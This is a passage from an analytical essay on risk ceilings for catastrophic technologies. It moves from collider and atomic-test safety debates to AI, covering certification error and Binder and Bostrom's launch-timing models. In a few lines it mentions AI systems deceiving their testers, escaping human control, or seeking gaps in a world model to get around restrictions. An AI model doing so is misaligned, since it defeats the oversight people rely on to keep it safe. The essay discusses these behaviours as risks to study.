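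The physicist Adrian Kent thought these reassurances were badly mistaken. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplied the bounds by the world population of about six billion. This gives up to 120 expected deaths under the CERN group's main bound and up to 60,000 under the weakest Brookhaven bound. Kent argues that nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected deaths is at least as bad. This multiplication is an ordinary way to compare risks of different sizes, though the leader of the CERN group called it "absurd".

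Kent accepts that the true risk may well be zero, since these figures are bounds, not estimates. But someone who relies on the bound alone must be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the bound. The lunar bounds are also less strict than they look, because they assume an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime, which would give the Moon a 37% ($e^{-1}$) chance of surviving. The bounds would be about fourteen times higher under the one-in-a-million standard that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to human survival.

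The CERN group made a plainer mistake when it said its result meant RHIC was safe to run for 500 million years. Its bound on the risk of destroying the Earth was 2 in 100 million per decade, which allows a 63% chance of doing so over that period. The Brookhaven group withdrew its own reassurances after Kent's criticism, but Kent understands that the American government had already relied partly on them when it let RHIC start.

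### How small is small enough?

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from large asteroids. Kent estimates the asteroid risk at roughly one in a billion per year. The test resembles the natural-rate limits proposed for AI, but it is a thousand times stricter than a limit set at Ord's figure for all natural risks. Kent rejects the test, arguing that an unavoidable risk doesn't justify adding an avoidable one, though he grants that many thoughtful people find it reasonable.

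He looked for a limit in radiation policy instead. British rules for buried nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly risk below one in a million for the small group of people most exposed, and a typical accident of the kind they covered might kill about five. If the same expected loss is the most a project may impose on the whole world, the limit is

$$\frac{10^{-6}\times5}{6\times10^{9}}\approx10^{-15}\text{ per year}$$

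or one in a million billion. Kent then adds future people. Ten billion people at a time, living a hundred years each for the billion years that Earth may remain habitable, come to $10^{17}$ lives, which lowers the limit to $10^{-22}$.

These figures are less well supported than the argument about 120 deaths. The British rule limited the risk to each exposed person, so taken literally it would allow a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone, a billion times Kent's limit. Regulators also tolerate far more than five millionths of an expected death a year from useful activities. The American reactor committee proposed a goal in 1980 of fewer than two cancer deaths per ten billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a large plant's yearly output. At Ord's natural rate, humanity's expected future is a thousandth of what Kent assumed, which would loosen his strictest limit to $10^{-19}$. Kent concedes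 that a project's benefits could justify a higher risk, though they could not make the risk negligible.

Tegmark and Bostrom accepted a much higher figure than Kent's. They took their bound of one planet-destroying event per billion years, assumed that nature would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators, and concluded that the collider risk was at most $10^{-12}$ per year, which they called reassuringly small. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent disputes both the derivation and the claim that this risk is reassuringly small. The billion-year bound relies on Earth's having formed late in cosmic history, but if planets face the same yearly danger whenever they form, a late formation date is no evidence about how large the danger is. This objection is strong for strangelets and black holes, where Tegmark and Bostrom have to rely on the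 survival of other planets and old stars. It is weaker for a collapse of the vacuum, which could destroy a region of space before any planet had formed there. Kent adds that on the Brookhaven group's most cautious assumptions, the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten, and the bound rises to $10^{-10}$.

An estimate this low is also only as good as the reasoning behind it. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* treats even a one-in-a-million chance of error as "alarmingly high" when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) develops the point. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at $10^{-12}$, but has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The total is about

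$$10^{-12}+10^{-6}\times10^{-3}\approx10^{-9}$$

which is a thousand times the published figure. *Probing the Improbable* identifies an actual flaw of this sort in an argument that was pivotal to RHIC's safety assessment.

### Compton's three in a million

Arthur Compton reportedly would have called off the atomic bomb tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower. This account comes from the writer Pearl Buck, whose interview with Compton was published in *American Weekly* in 1959.

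Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. In their Los Alamos report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller argued from physical principles that a runaway reaction was unreasonable to expect. They gave no probability, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the original analysis, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

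Still, Compton never corrected Buck's account, and Kent infers that Compton said it and regarded such a risk as roughly the most he could accept to get the bomb during the war. The story is therefore decent evidence of how much risk Compton would tolerate, but it tells us little about how large the risk was. It is also a little suspicious that an estimate nobody can trace came out just under the limit. Whatever the number, the decision is a poor model for public policy because the people whose lives were at stake knew nothing about it.

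### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator could copy the practice of setting a risk limit before anyone applies for approval, and MEM's method of dividing the total allowed risk among the systems that contribute to it. The limits themselves are harder to copy, because engineers chose them for accidents that kill some people, not everyone. The table applies each limit to the yearly risk of human extinction, assuming a population of eight billion and a natural extinction rate of one in a million per year.

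| Limit | Yearly probability | Expected deaths per year | Humanity's expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEM, for one system | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 91,000 years |
| NRC goal for prompt death | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 | 670,000 years |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion | 8 | 999,000 years |
| Kent's limit from radiation policy | 1 in a million billion | 0.000008 | almost exactly a million years |

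If a technology gave each person an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of dying each year, about 80,000 people would die annually and humanity would survive. If the same chance applied to everyone at once, the average annual death toll would be identical, but most centuries would have no deaths and eventually everyone would die together. MEM distinguishes the two cases only by being stricter about large accidents. Twenty systems that each posed this shared risk, the number used in MEM's calculation, would cut humanity's expected survival to about 5,000 years.

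The risks in the last two rows differ by a factor of a million, but expected survival is almost the same. Someone who cares mainly about how long humanity lasts therefore has little reason to set a limit as low as Kent's. His figure comes from treating expected deaths the same way everywhere, and it appeals most to people who think nobody may impose even a tiny risk on billions of others without their agreement.

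Nuclear and railway regulators can also learn from failure. The Three Mile Island accident led to the NRC's safety goals, and engineers can count cases of core damage as warnings long before an accident kills many people. No one could revise a limit after an extinction, so AI developers would need a warning sign as dependable as core damage. Nobody has yet established which failures in present systems predict a catastrophe from later ones. Some of the danger also resembles sabotage more than equipment failure, because it involves people who misuse a system or a system that deceives its testers. The NRC left sabotage out of its goals because it could not measure the risk.

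The background risk is also less settled for AI. Governments count accident and cancer deaths every year, and a new reactor does not change how many people die in car crashes. Estimates of extinction risk are far rougher, and AI might itself raise or lower the chance of a war or pandemic. The cosmic-ray argument has no counterpart for AI, because advanced AI systems have no natural equivalent with a long record to check. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound does not generally cover disasters that become possible only with new technology.

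Reactor and railway operators answer to an outside authority that can refuse permission. In the collider dispute, the laboratories chose the experts who judged their experiments, and AI developers who write their own risk limits are in much the same position. Kent wanted scientists and the public to agree on acceptable bounds on risk well before any hypothetically risky experiment, in debates that included experts with no stake in the experiment.

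## A fixed ceiling that comparison cannot raise

A fixed ceiling would limit AI risk in advance, as Kent wanted for physics. A developer who couldn't show that a system's risk was below the ceiling would not be allowed to build it, even if a rival was about to build something worse or a pandemic might kill everyone first.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that companies have strong incentives to decide that whatever risk they have already found is acceptable. Setting the ceiling in advance prevents this, although it also gives companies a reason to underestimate the risk. If comparisons can raise the ceiling, companies can argue for a higher one with every new system, because they can nearly always find a rival or a disease that looks more dangerous.

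### Consent, permanence and repeated gambles

Some organisations treat a risk as acceptable only if the people who bear it have agreed to it. Almost nobody has agreed to the risk from advanced AI. People can avoid the risk of flying by staying at home, but they can't opt out of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and nobody can ask the people who would have been born later. This lack of consent is probably the best reason to ignore what rivals do. If a company has no right to risk strangers' lives, it doesn't gain that right because another company is about to risk them too.

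Taken strictly, the consent argument forbids far too much. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and if any one person could veto a risk, traffic would stop and every power station would close. People accept traffic because nearly everyone benefits from it and elected governments set the rules. So the argument supports a ceiling chosen by a public authority rather than a ceiling of zero, but it doesn't determine the number.

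The permanence of extinction matters partly because it removes the usual penalties. After an ordinary industrial disaster, courts can make a company pay, and the fear of paying makes other companies careful. No court would exist after human extinction. Permanence also makes a ceiling that is too loose a worse mistake than one that is too strict, because a later government can relax a strict ceiling, but nobody would be left to tighten one that had allowed extinction. Humanity would still lose some years of AI's benefits under a ceiling that was too strict, and people who die for lack of those benefits lose everything, which is the basis of a separate case for accepting more risk.

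People who accept one gamble with extinction may also find it hard to refuse the next. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone willing to take such a gamble for a good reason will keep finding good reasons. If each gamble carries a 1% risk of extinction, a hundred carry a 63% risk and five hundred carry more than 99%. Promising to stop after the next one doesn't help, because people can make the same promise again next time. The essay concludes that humanity has to stop taking these gambles now.

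That conclusion is too strong. Repeated gambles make extinction nearly certain only if the risks don't shrink quickly enough. If the first gamble carries a 1% risk of extinction and each later one carries half as much as the one before, the total stays below 2% however many there are. A society could accept some risk without dooming itself if it kept a running total and stopped at a fixed limit. The argument supports a ceiling on the total risk from all such gambles, which is stricter than a separate limit for each system. One commenter on the essay also objects that a successful AI project could leave the world safe enough that no more gambles follow.

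### The numbers proposed for AI

Many people want a ceiling, but few have published one.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares AI with nuclear power. A reactor operator has to show a regulator through quantitative analysis that a meltdown is extremely unlikely, and Russell thinks AI developers should have to meet a similar requirement. But the limits used for nuclear accidents would be much too loose for extinction. Applied to AI, the American limit of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years would allow each system a 1% risk of killing everyone per century, and fifty independent systems a combined risk of 39%.

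Max Tegmark, who worked with Bostrom on collider risk, wants AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that an extremely powerful AI escapes human control. The name refers to Arthur Compton's three-in-a-million limit for the first atomic test. In 2025, Tegmark estimated the constant at about 90%. The constant is an estimate of the risk, so a regulator would still need a ceiling to compare it with.

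Koessler and colleagues propose no figure for AI. They found that most regulators in other industries copy existing limits, and that many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. An AI regulator that applied this limit to extinction would allow as much risk as Ord estimates for all natural risks combined. Limits for accidents that kill a thousand people vary more, from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. Keeping expected deaths the same for an accident that kills eight billion people lowers these limits to about 1 in 8 trillion and 1 in 800 quadrillion. Kent's limit of one in a quadrillion falls between them. A regulator could therefore cite precedents for ceilings that differ by a factor of nearly a trillion.

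The structure of other industries' rules may be more useful than their numbers. Many industries set two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further safety would cost grossly more than it is worth. British nuclear regulators set the upper limit for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and treat anything below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. An AI ceiling of this kind would leave room to weigh costs and benefits only for systems already below it.

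Researchers at Berkeley have recommended "intolerable" risk thresholds in eight areas, from biological weapons to discrimination. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes such a threshold as a measurable point at which a specific dangerous scenario becomes possible. In practice, this mostly limits what a system can do, with a margin for error, and doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe. The researchers also want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, because food and drug regulators don't let manufacturers be the only judges of their own products.

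AI companies have avoided probabilities too. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed policies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued between December 2023 and March 2025. None stated how much risk would be acceptable after all safeguards were in place. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that developers still mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. They note that in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, not manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

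Collman and colleagues want companies to publish their estimates of total risk, including risk from dangers nobody has thought of yet. But even these severe critics don't ask for a fixed ceiling. They would halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits, so a large enough benefit could justify a large risk.

### What the public says it would accept

If consent means collective approval, surveys can help show what people would approve. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians by Noetel's team at the University of Queensland. In the survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lives by twenty years. 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk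 from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a fifty-year delay.

"As safe as aviation" has to be converted into a number before it can serve as a ceiling. According to Noetel, the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times that of commercial flights, which kill about 150 people a year. If AI may cause 150 expected deaths a year and the only danger is the death of all eight billion people, the ceiling is about 1 in 53 million per year. Koessler and colleagues cite a design limit in American aviation rules of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. For an AI system that runs all 8,760 hours of the year, that limit gives a ceiling of about 1 in 114,000 per year. The second ceiling is more than 400 times the first, and the respondents probably had neither in mind.

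The answers are also hard to reconcile. A 1% risk is about half a million times the stricter of those two ceilings, yet only half of the respondents ruled it out when the question offered large benefits. Support for a delay also doesn't show that people would accept the remaining 0.5% risk, which equals about 5,000 years of natural extinction risk. The survey is good evidence that most Australians want much less risk than experts attribute to AI and that many would wait to reduce it, but it is weak evidence for any particular limit.

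Some regulators have instead looked at the risks people already accept through their behaviour, such as driving. This method works poorly for a risk that everyone shares. A nervous driver can reduce their risk by not driving, but someone who stops using a chatbot faces almost the same risk of extinction as before. Heavy use of AI products is therefore weak evidence that people accept that risk.

### When a ceiling forbids the safer choice

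A ceiling that ignores benefits can make humanity less safe. Suppose that without advanced AI there is a 10% risk of existential catastrophe this century from war and engineered disease. An AI system would add a one-time risk of 2%, but if all went well it would cut those other dangers to 3%. The total risk with AI is then

$$1-(0.98\times0.97)\approx4.9\%$$

A ceiling of one in a million forbids the system, which leaves humanity with twice the risk it would face with the system. Applying the ceiling to all causes of catastrophe together doesn't help, because the total risk would exceed it whether the system was allowed or forbidden. Somebody would still have to compare the two options.

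Even *On extinction risk over time and AI* makes an exception for this case, if AI "convincingly" lowers the overall risk of extinction. It makes another exception when the alternative is worse than extinction, such as a permanent and brutal world dictatorship.

Defenders of a strict ceiling can reply that the example assumes knowledge nobody has. The 3% is a guess about how an AI that doesn't exist yet would affect future wars, and the company making the guess will often profit from it. If a favourable guess is enough to lift the ceiling, companies will lift it often. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence for an exception, preferably from people with no stake in the project, but not to refuse every exception. Someone who was sure that the ceiling doubled the total risk, and kept to it anyway, would need to believe that causing a catastrophe is much worse than failing to prevent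 one.

### Certifying one in a million

The practical objection is that nobody could show that a system meets so low a limit, because the safety argument itself might be wrong, as in the collider dispute. *Probing the Improbable*, by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, gives a general formula for this. Let $q$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, $r_{\text{sound}}$ the risk of catastrophe if it is sound, and $r_{\text{flawed}}$ the risk if it is flawed. The risk that people actually face is

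$$r=(1-q)\,r_{\text{sound}}+q\,r_{\text{flawed}}$$

The safety report supplies only $r_{\text{sound}}$.

Consider the verifier from guaranteed safe AI. It certifies that a system's risk of catastrophe is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its world model is wrong, and a wrong model would leave a 1% risk. The total is

$$(10^{-6}\times0.99)+(0.01\times0.01)\approx0.000101$$

or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the certified figure. A better certificate would barely help. If the verifier had certified one in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 10,000, because nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong. The table keeps the certificate at one in a million and changes the other two numbers.

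| Chance that the world model is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 1 in 500,000 |

The top row may be the most realistic for AI. If the world model is wrong, the certificate provides little assurance, and a regulator has to rely on what people believed without it. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher's estimate was 10%. A system trying to get around its restrictions might also look for situations that the world model left out.

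A 1% chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got the same scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. One safety argument for RHIC, the collider at Brookhaven, had about thirty steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would still have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far higher than the reported risk.

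They divide possible mistakes into errors of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A computer-checked proof nearly eliminates errors of calculation, but it would not have caught the missing reaction, because it shows only that a conclusion follows from a world model that may itself be incomplete.

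Independent arguments reduce the risk more. Suppose two teams build separate world models, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong only once in 10,000 cases, and the total risk falls to about 2 in a million. But if both teams misunderstand AI deception in the same way, their models will share the error, and the second certificate will barely reduce the risk.

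One objection to this reasoning is that it would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so dropping one is no more likely to cause a disaster than not dropping it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the ignored warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. Both replies are good arguments against a complete ban on risky action, but they don't show how a developer could demonstrate a risk below one in a million.

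A supporter of the ceiling can accept all this and conclude that developers should wait until they can show that a system is safe enough, just as the builder of a reactor would have to. Applied consistently, this view leads to a ban on the most advanced systems, perhaps for decades, which some supporters want. Koessler and colleagues prefer a compromise. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they recommend that companies use a risk limit to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

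### Why relative measures are easier to estimate

Others respond by measuring only how much a system changes the risk, because some of the unknown quantities then cancel out. Nobody knows how many terrorist groups will try to make a biological weapon, but a company can give one set of volunteers its new model and another set an older model, and compare how well they do on a harmless version of the task. If the new model raises the volunteers' success rate by a fifth, it raises the risk from such groups by roughly a fifth, however many groups there are.

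A regulator needs to know the baseline risk, which cancelled out of the comparison. Increasing a risk by a fifth hardly matters if it starts at one in a billion, but adds a whole percentage point if it starts at 5%. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so they want companies to state any increase in absolute terms.

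The method also fails for the danger that many supporters of a ceiling fear most, an AI system that escapes human control. Koessler and colleagues usually favour marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but they separate this from dangers that AI creates, such as loss of control. Because that danger does not exist without AI, its marginal risk against a world without AI is the same as its absolute risk and just as hard to estimate. Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data. A company can get a smaller number by taking its rivals' systems as the baseline, but then it must also estimate how likely those systems are to escape control.

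## Accepting a one-time AI risk to end a continuing risk

If a government forbids an AI system because its risk exceeds a fixed limit, people remain exposed to every other danger while they wait for a safer system. If a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could remove those dangers, it may be worth accepting some AI risk to avoid each additional year of exposure to them.

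### Dangers that grow with time and dangers that come once

The distinction between state risk and transition risk comes from chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates state risk with an asteroid strike, which is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody deflects the asteroid. Because state risk accumulates over time, people have a reason to leave a dangerous state as soon as they can.

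Hurrying through a transition may not reduce its risk. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the risk. Whether to hurry depends on the particular transition. With AI, the main reason to delay is that researchers might make the transition safer first.

Ord discusses the distinction between state risks and transition risks in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*. He thinks human-made risks are far larger than natural ones. Since state risks tend to be natural and transition risks tend to be human-made, the Forum entry concludes that most existential risk comes from transitions. If that is right, it weakens the case for launching AI early, because ending a continuing danger does little good if the danger consists mostly of asteroids and volcanoes. But the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because some state risks, such as nuclear arsenals, are human-made.

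*Superintelligence* also contains an argument that doesn't depend on a continuing risk. Suppose that creating superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction and that another new technology, such as advanced nanotechnology, carries a 5% risk. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it could help people handle nanotechnology safely, so the total risk is about 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, it probably does little to make superintelligence safer, so humanity faces both risks, for a combined risk of 14.5%.

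Because nobody knows when a one-off danger of this kind will arrive, someone choosing a launch date can treat it much like a state risk. If a technology carries a 5% risk and is equally likely to appear in any of the next fifty years, it adds about 0.1 percentage points to the risk of each year's delay.

All of this assumes that AI would reduce the continuing risk. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, think safe and robust AI could in principle automate many of the measures that prevent other catastrophes. They also think that if humanity dies out within a century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause, so preventing human-caused catastrophes would matter much more than protection from nature. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that a superintelligence could help governments avoid wars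 and counter new biological weapons. These claims about what AI could do are weak evidence that it would do so.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a heart patient's choice about a dangerous operation, and objects to comparing it to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the table, but without surgery the chance of a fatal heart attack keeps accumulating. It might still be sensible to wait a while if a better surgeon will soon be available. The comparison captures the structure of the choice well but leaves out the problem of consent.

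### The break-even risk

Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimalist model of the best time to launch. Let $d$ be the background hazard, here the yearly chance that something other than the new AI system causes human extinction. If nobody launches, humanity survives to year $t$ with probability $e^{-dt}$. Let $q(t)$ be the chance that a system launched in year $t$ kills everyone. It starts at $q_0$, and safety research reduces it at a constant proportional rate $k$, so

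$$q(t)=q_0e^{-kt}$$

In the model, a successful launch ends all danger for good. Humanity therefore succeeds if it survives until the launch and the launch goes well:

$$P(t)=e^{-dt}\,(1-q(t))$$

The best launch date is the one that makes $P$ as large as possible. Differentiating gives

$$P'(t)=e^{-dt}\,[\,kq-d(1-q)\,]$$

Inside the brackets, $kq$ is the AI risk that another year of research removes, and $d(1-q)$ is the chance of success that humanity loses to other dangers during that year. The two are equal when

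$$q^*=\frac{d}{d+k}$$

This is the break-even risk. Humanity should wait while the AI risk is above $q^*$ and launch once it has fallen that far.

Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, which is a little under 10% a century, and safety research removes about a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. Waiting another year then breaks even when the AI risk is about 1%. If the AI risk is 5%, another year of work removes about 0.5 percentage points of AI risk and adds about 0.1 points of background risk, so waiting is better. If it is 0.5%, the year removes only 0.05 points and adds the same background risk, so launching is better.

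The table keeps $k$ at 0.1 and changes the background hazard. In each row the AI risk starts at 10%.

| Background hazard per year | Break-even AI risk | Best wait | Total risk of extinction, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (natural causes only) | about 1 in 100,000 | 92 years | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 23 years | 3.3% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 1 year | just under 10% |

The starting risk affects only how long to wait. At a hazard of 0.1%, someone who thinks AI launched today would be 50% likely to kill everyone should wait 39 years instead of 23, then launch at the same 1% risk. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is now can still agree on the limit if they agree on $d$ and $k$.

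They will probably disagree about $d$. The top row uses Ord's natural extinction rate, which is the right background hazard only if nothing else threatens humanity, so the natural-rate limit is a special case of this model. Someone who adds a 0.1% yearly risk from war and engineered disease gets a limit about a thousand times higher.

The model also helps settle whether a one-off AI risk may equal a year of natural risk or a century of it, which the natural rate alone leaves open. When $d$ is much smaller than $k$, the break-even risk is very close to $d/k$, or the background risk over $1/k$ years. With $k$ at 0.1, that is ten years' worth. The period depends on how fast safety improves, because that determines how long people would have to wait for a given reduction. This reasoning applies only if a successful AI would also end the natural risk, and otherwise gives no reason to accept even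 one year's worth.

There is also a longest wait that could ever be worthwhile, however fast safety improves. Even if waiting removed the AI risk entirely, it would be a bad bargain once the background risk during the wait exceeded the original AI risk. That happens after

$$T=\frac{-\ln(1-q_0)}{d}$$

years. For a starting risk of 10%, this is about 105 years at a hazard of 0.1%, and about 105,000 years if only natural disasters threaten humanity.

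### Launching later and never launching

Under the model, far more risk is acceptable if the only alternative to launching now is never launching. Humanity can succeed only by launching, and a constant hazard eventually causes extinction if it never does. A launch with a 99% risk of extinction is therefore better than no launch, even if asteroids and volcanoes are the only other dangers. The formula gives the same result if $k$ is zero, because waiting then makes AI no safer and the break-even risk becomes 100%.

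Few people would accept that gamble to escape a volcano that might not erupt for a million years. A less extreme comparison looks only at a fixed period, and the break-even risk is then the background risk over that period. These are the results for a hazard of 0.1% a year:

| Alternative to launching now | Highest AI risk worth accepting now |
|---|---|
| Launching later, with $k$ at 0.1 | 1.0% |
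| Never launching, judged over a century | 9.5% |
| Never launching, judged over a thousand years | 63% |
| Never launching, judged over all time | just under 100% |

Bostrom's own calculations show the same gap. He counts the expected years of life of people alive today and assumes an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching at once then beats never launching as long as the risk of universal death is below about 97%. But when he allows for a later launch, the best date comes when the risk has fallen to

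$$\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

where $m_0$ is a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, $m_1$ is the chance after a successful one, and $r$ is the rate of safety progress. With his lifespans and a 10% yearly fall in AI risk, this comes to about 19%. The acceptable risk drops from 97% to 19% although his view of AI's benefits is exactly the same.

Even a good argument against giving up superintelligence forever therefore doesn't justify launching it today. Most people in the dispute want it eventually. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligence as an almost certain disaster and propose a treaty against it with no end date, seem to favour building it after a very long delay.

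However, a delay can become permanent, and Bostrom describes how this might happen without anybody intending it. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each group may prefer to wait a few more decades, and the next group will then prefer the same. The model counts a permanent ban as a failure, so the yearly chance of a delay becoming permanent adds to $d$. A yearly chance of 0.1% would double a background hazard of 0.1% and raise the break-even risk from about 1% to 2%.

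The model treats a permanent ban as equally bad as extinction, which is hard to believe. Without superintelligence, humanity could expect to last another thousand years at a hazard of 0.1% a year, or a million at the natural rate. The model gives those years no weight because it assumes the future after a successful launch is so valuable that nothing before it matters. Someone who highly values a thousand years of ordinary human life should accept less risk to avoid a ban.

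### Partial success, worse failures and uneven progress

A successful AI might leave some of the background danger in place. If the aim is to maximise how long humanity can expect to survive, Bostrom's formula for individual lifespans applies to the whole species. Let $d_1$ be the yearly extinction risk that remains after a successful launch. The break-even risk becomes

$$q^*=\frac{d-d_1}{d+k}$$

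If AI only halves a hazard of 0.1%, the highest acceptable launch risk falls from about 1% to 0.5%. If AI doesn't change the hazard, no launch risk is worth accepting on these grounds. If AI makes wars more likely, even a launch with no immediate risk would shorten humanity's expected future.

The gain from accepting a one-time risk also depends on how much risk remains afterward. Harris's *Summary*, a guide to Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, reports Thorstad's finding that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. Avoiding a catastrophe this year is worth less if another is likely to follow. Someone who expects the world to stay dangerous after superintelligence therefore can't justify a large gamble by pointing to billions of years of safety.

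The assumption that failure means extinction could be wrong in either direction. A superintelligence that escaped human control might not kill everyone, as Bostrom points out. If the only aim is to avoid extinction, $q$ should include only the failures that cause it, and developers could accept a higher chance of losing control. But a permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives, and some failures could be worse than extinction, such as a world of lasting misery. If a failed launch is as much worse than extinction as a successful launch is better, the break-even risk is half as large, because each percentage point of failure risk reduces the expected value of launching by twice as much.

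Safety progress is unlikely to be steady either. Bostrom expects it to speed up once researchers have the actual system to study, then slow as they run out of easier problems. If progress slows and $k$ falls from 10% a year to 1%, the break-even risk rises from about 1% to 9% at a background hazard of 0.1%. A higher limit is reasonable if safety research has gone as far as it can, because waiting then achieves little. But a company could also raise its own limit by neglecting safety research. A regulator who used this formula would therefore have to set $k$ at the rate a serious effort could achieve, whatever the company was doing.

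Applying the formula one year at a time can also go wrong. Suppose research stalls for five years, then produces a breakthrough that cuts the AI risk from 10% to 1%. During the stall $k$ is zero, so under the formula an immediate launch at 10% is acceptable. But someone who foresaw the breakthrough would wait, because waiting five years adds only about 0.5 percentage points of background risk and removes nine percentage points of AI risk. Deciding when to launch therefore requires a forecast of future progress, and nobody has a reliable one.

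Another weakness is that the model treats the time before a launch only as a chance to improve AI safety or as exposure to other dangers. Governments can also use that time to reduce the other dangers directly, such as by negotiating arms reductions or developing vaccines faster, perhaps with the help of AI systems much narrower and easier to control than a superintelligence. If such measures halved the background hazard, they would roughly halve the break-even risk. The strength of pandemics as a reason to launch therefore depends on how much of that danger people could remove without launching.

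Bostrom thinks that if background death rates change sharply around the time advanced AI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, for instance because weaker AI systems help people make biological weapons. In the model, a more dangerous world justifies a riskier launch. AI developers could therefore cite the damage done by earlier AI systems, or the threat from their rivals' next ones, as a reason to accept more risk from their own.

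### When the person deciding faces more danger than humanity does

The calculation so far assumes that somebody chooses the launch date for the good of humanity. In practice, as Bostrom says, nobody fully controls the timing, and the people who influence it want different things.

Binder's main warning is about actors who care mostly about their own survival. A government threatened by nuclear war might estimate its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, even in fairly peaceful times, while humanity's chance of extinction is only 0.1% a year. If the government used its own figure for $d$, it would launch at an AI risk of up to about 9%, nine times the break-even risk for humanity. At any AI risk between 1% and 9%, a launch would improve the government's chance of survival but reduce humanity's.

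Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase the total risk. If the technique reduces the AI risk from above 9% to somewhere between 1% and 9%, the government will launch even though humanity would be better off if it waited.

Whether the technique makes things worse depends on who would have launched without it. Suppose the government is the only developer and its system carries a 20% risk. Without the technique, the government will improve the system for about eight years and launch when the risk has fallen to 9%, for a total risk of about 10% including the background hazard. If somebody publishes a technique that cuts the system's risk to 5%, the government will launch at once and humanity will face a 5% risk. It would be safer still for the government to keep waiting, but the technique roughly halves the total risk.

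The result is different if a more careful developer already has the technique and plans to wait until its own system's risk falls from 5% to 1%. That takes about 16 years, and the total risk, including the background hazard, is about 2.6%. Suppose the government's system has a risk of 80%, high enough that the government would not launch within those 16 years. If the careful developer publishes the technique and this cuts the government's risk to 5%, the government launches immediately and the total risk nearly doubles. Binder's warning is therefore right when a technique lets a reckless actor overtake a careful one. But it is a poor reason to keep safety research secret in general, since many techniques will go to people who would have launched anyway.

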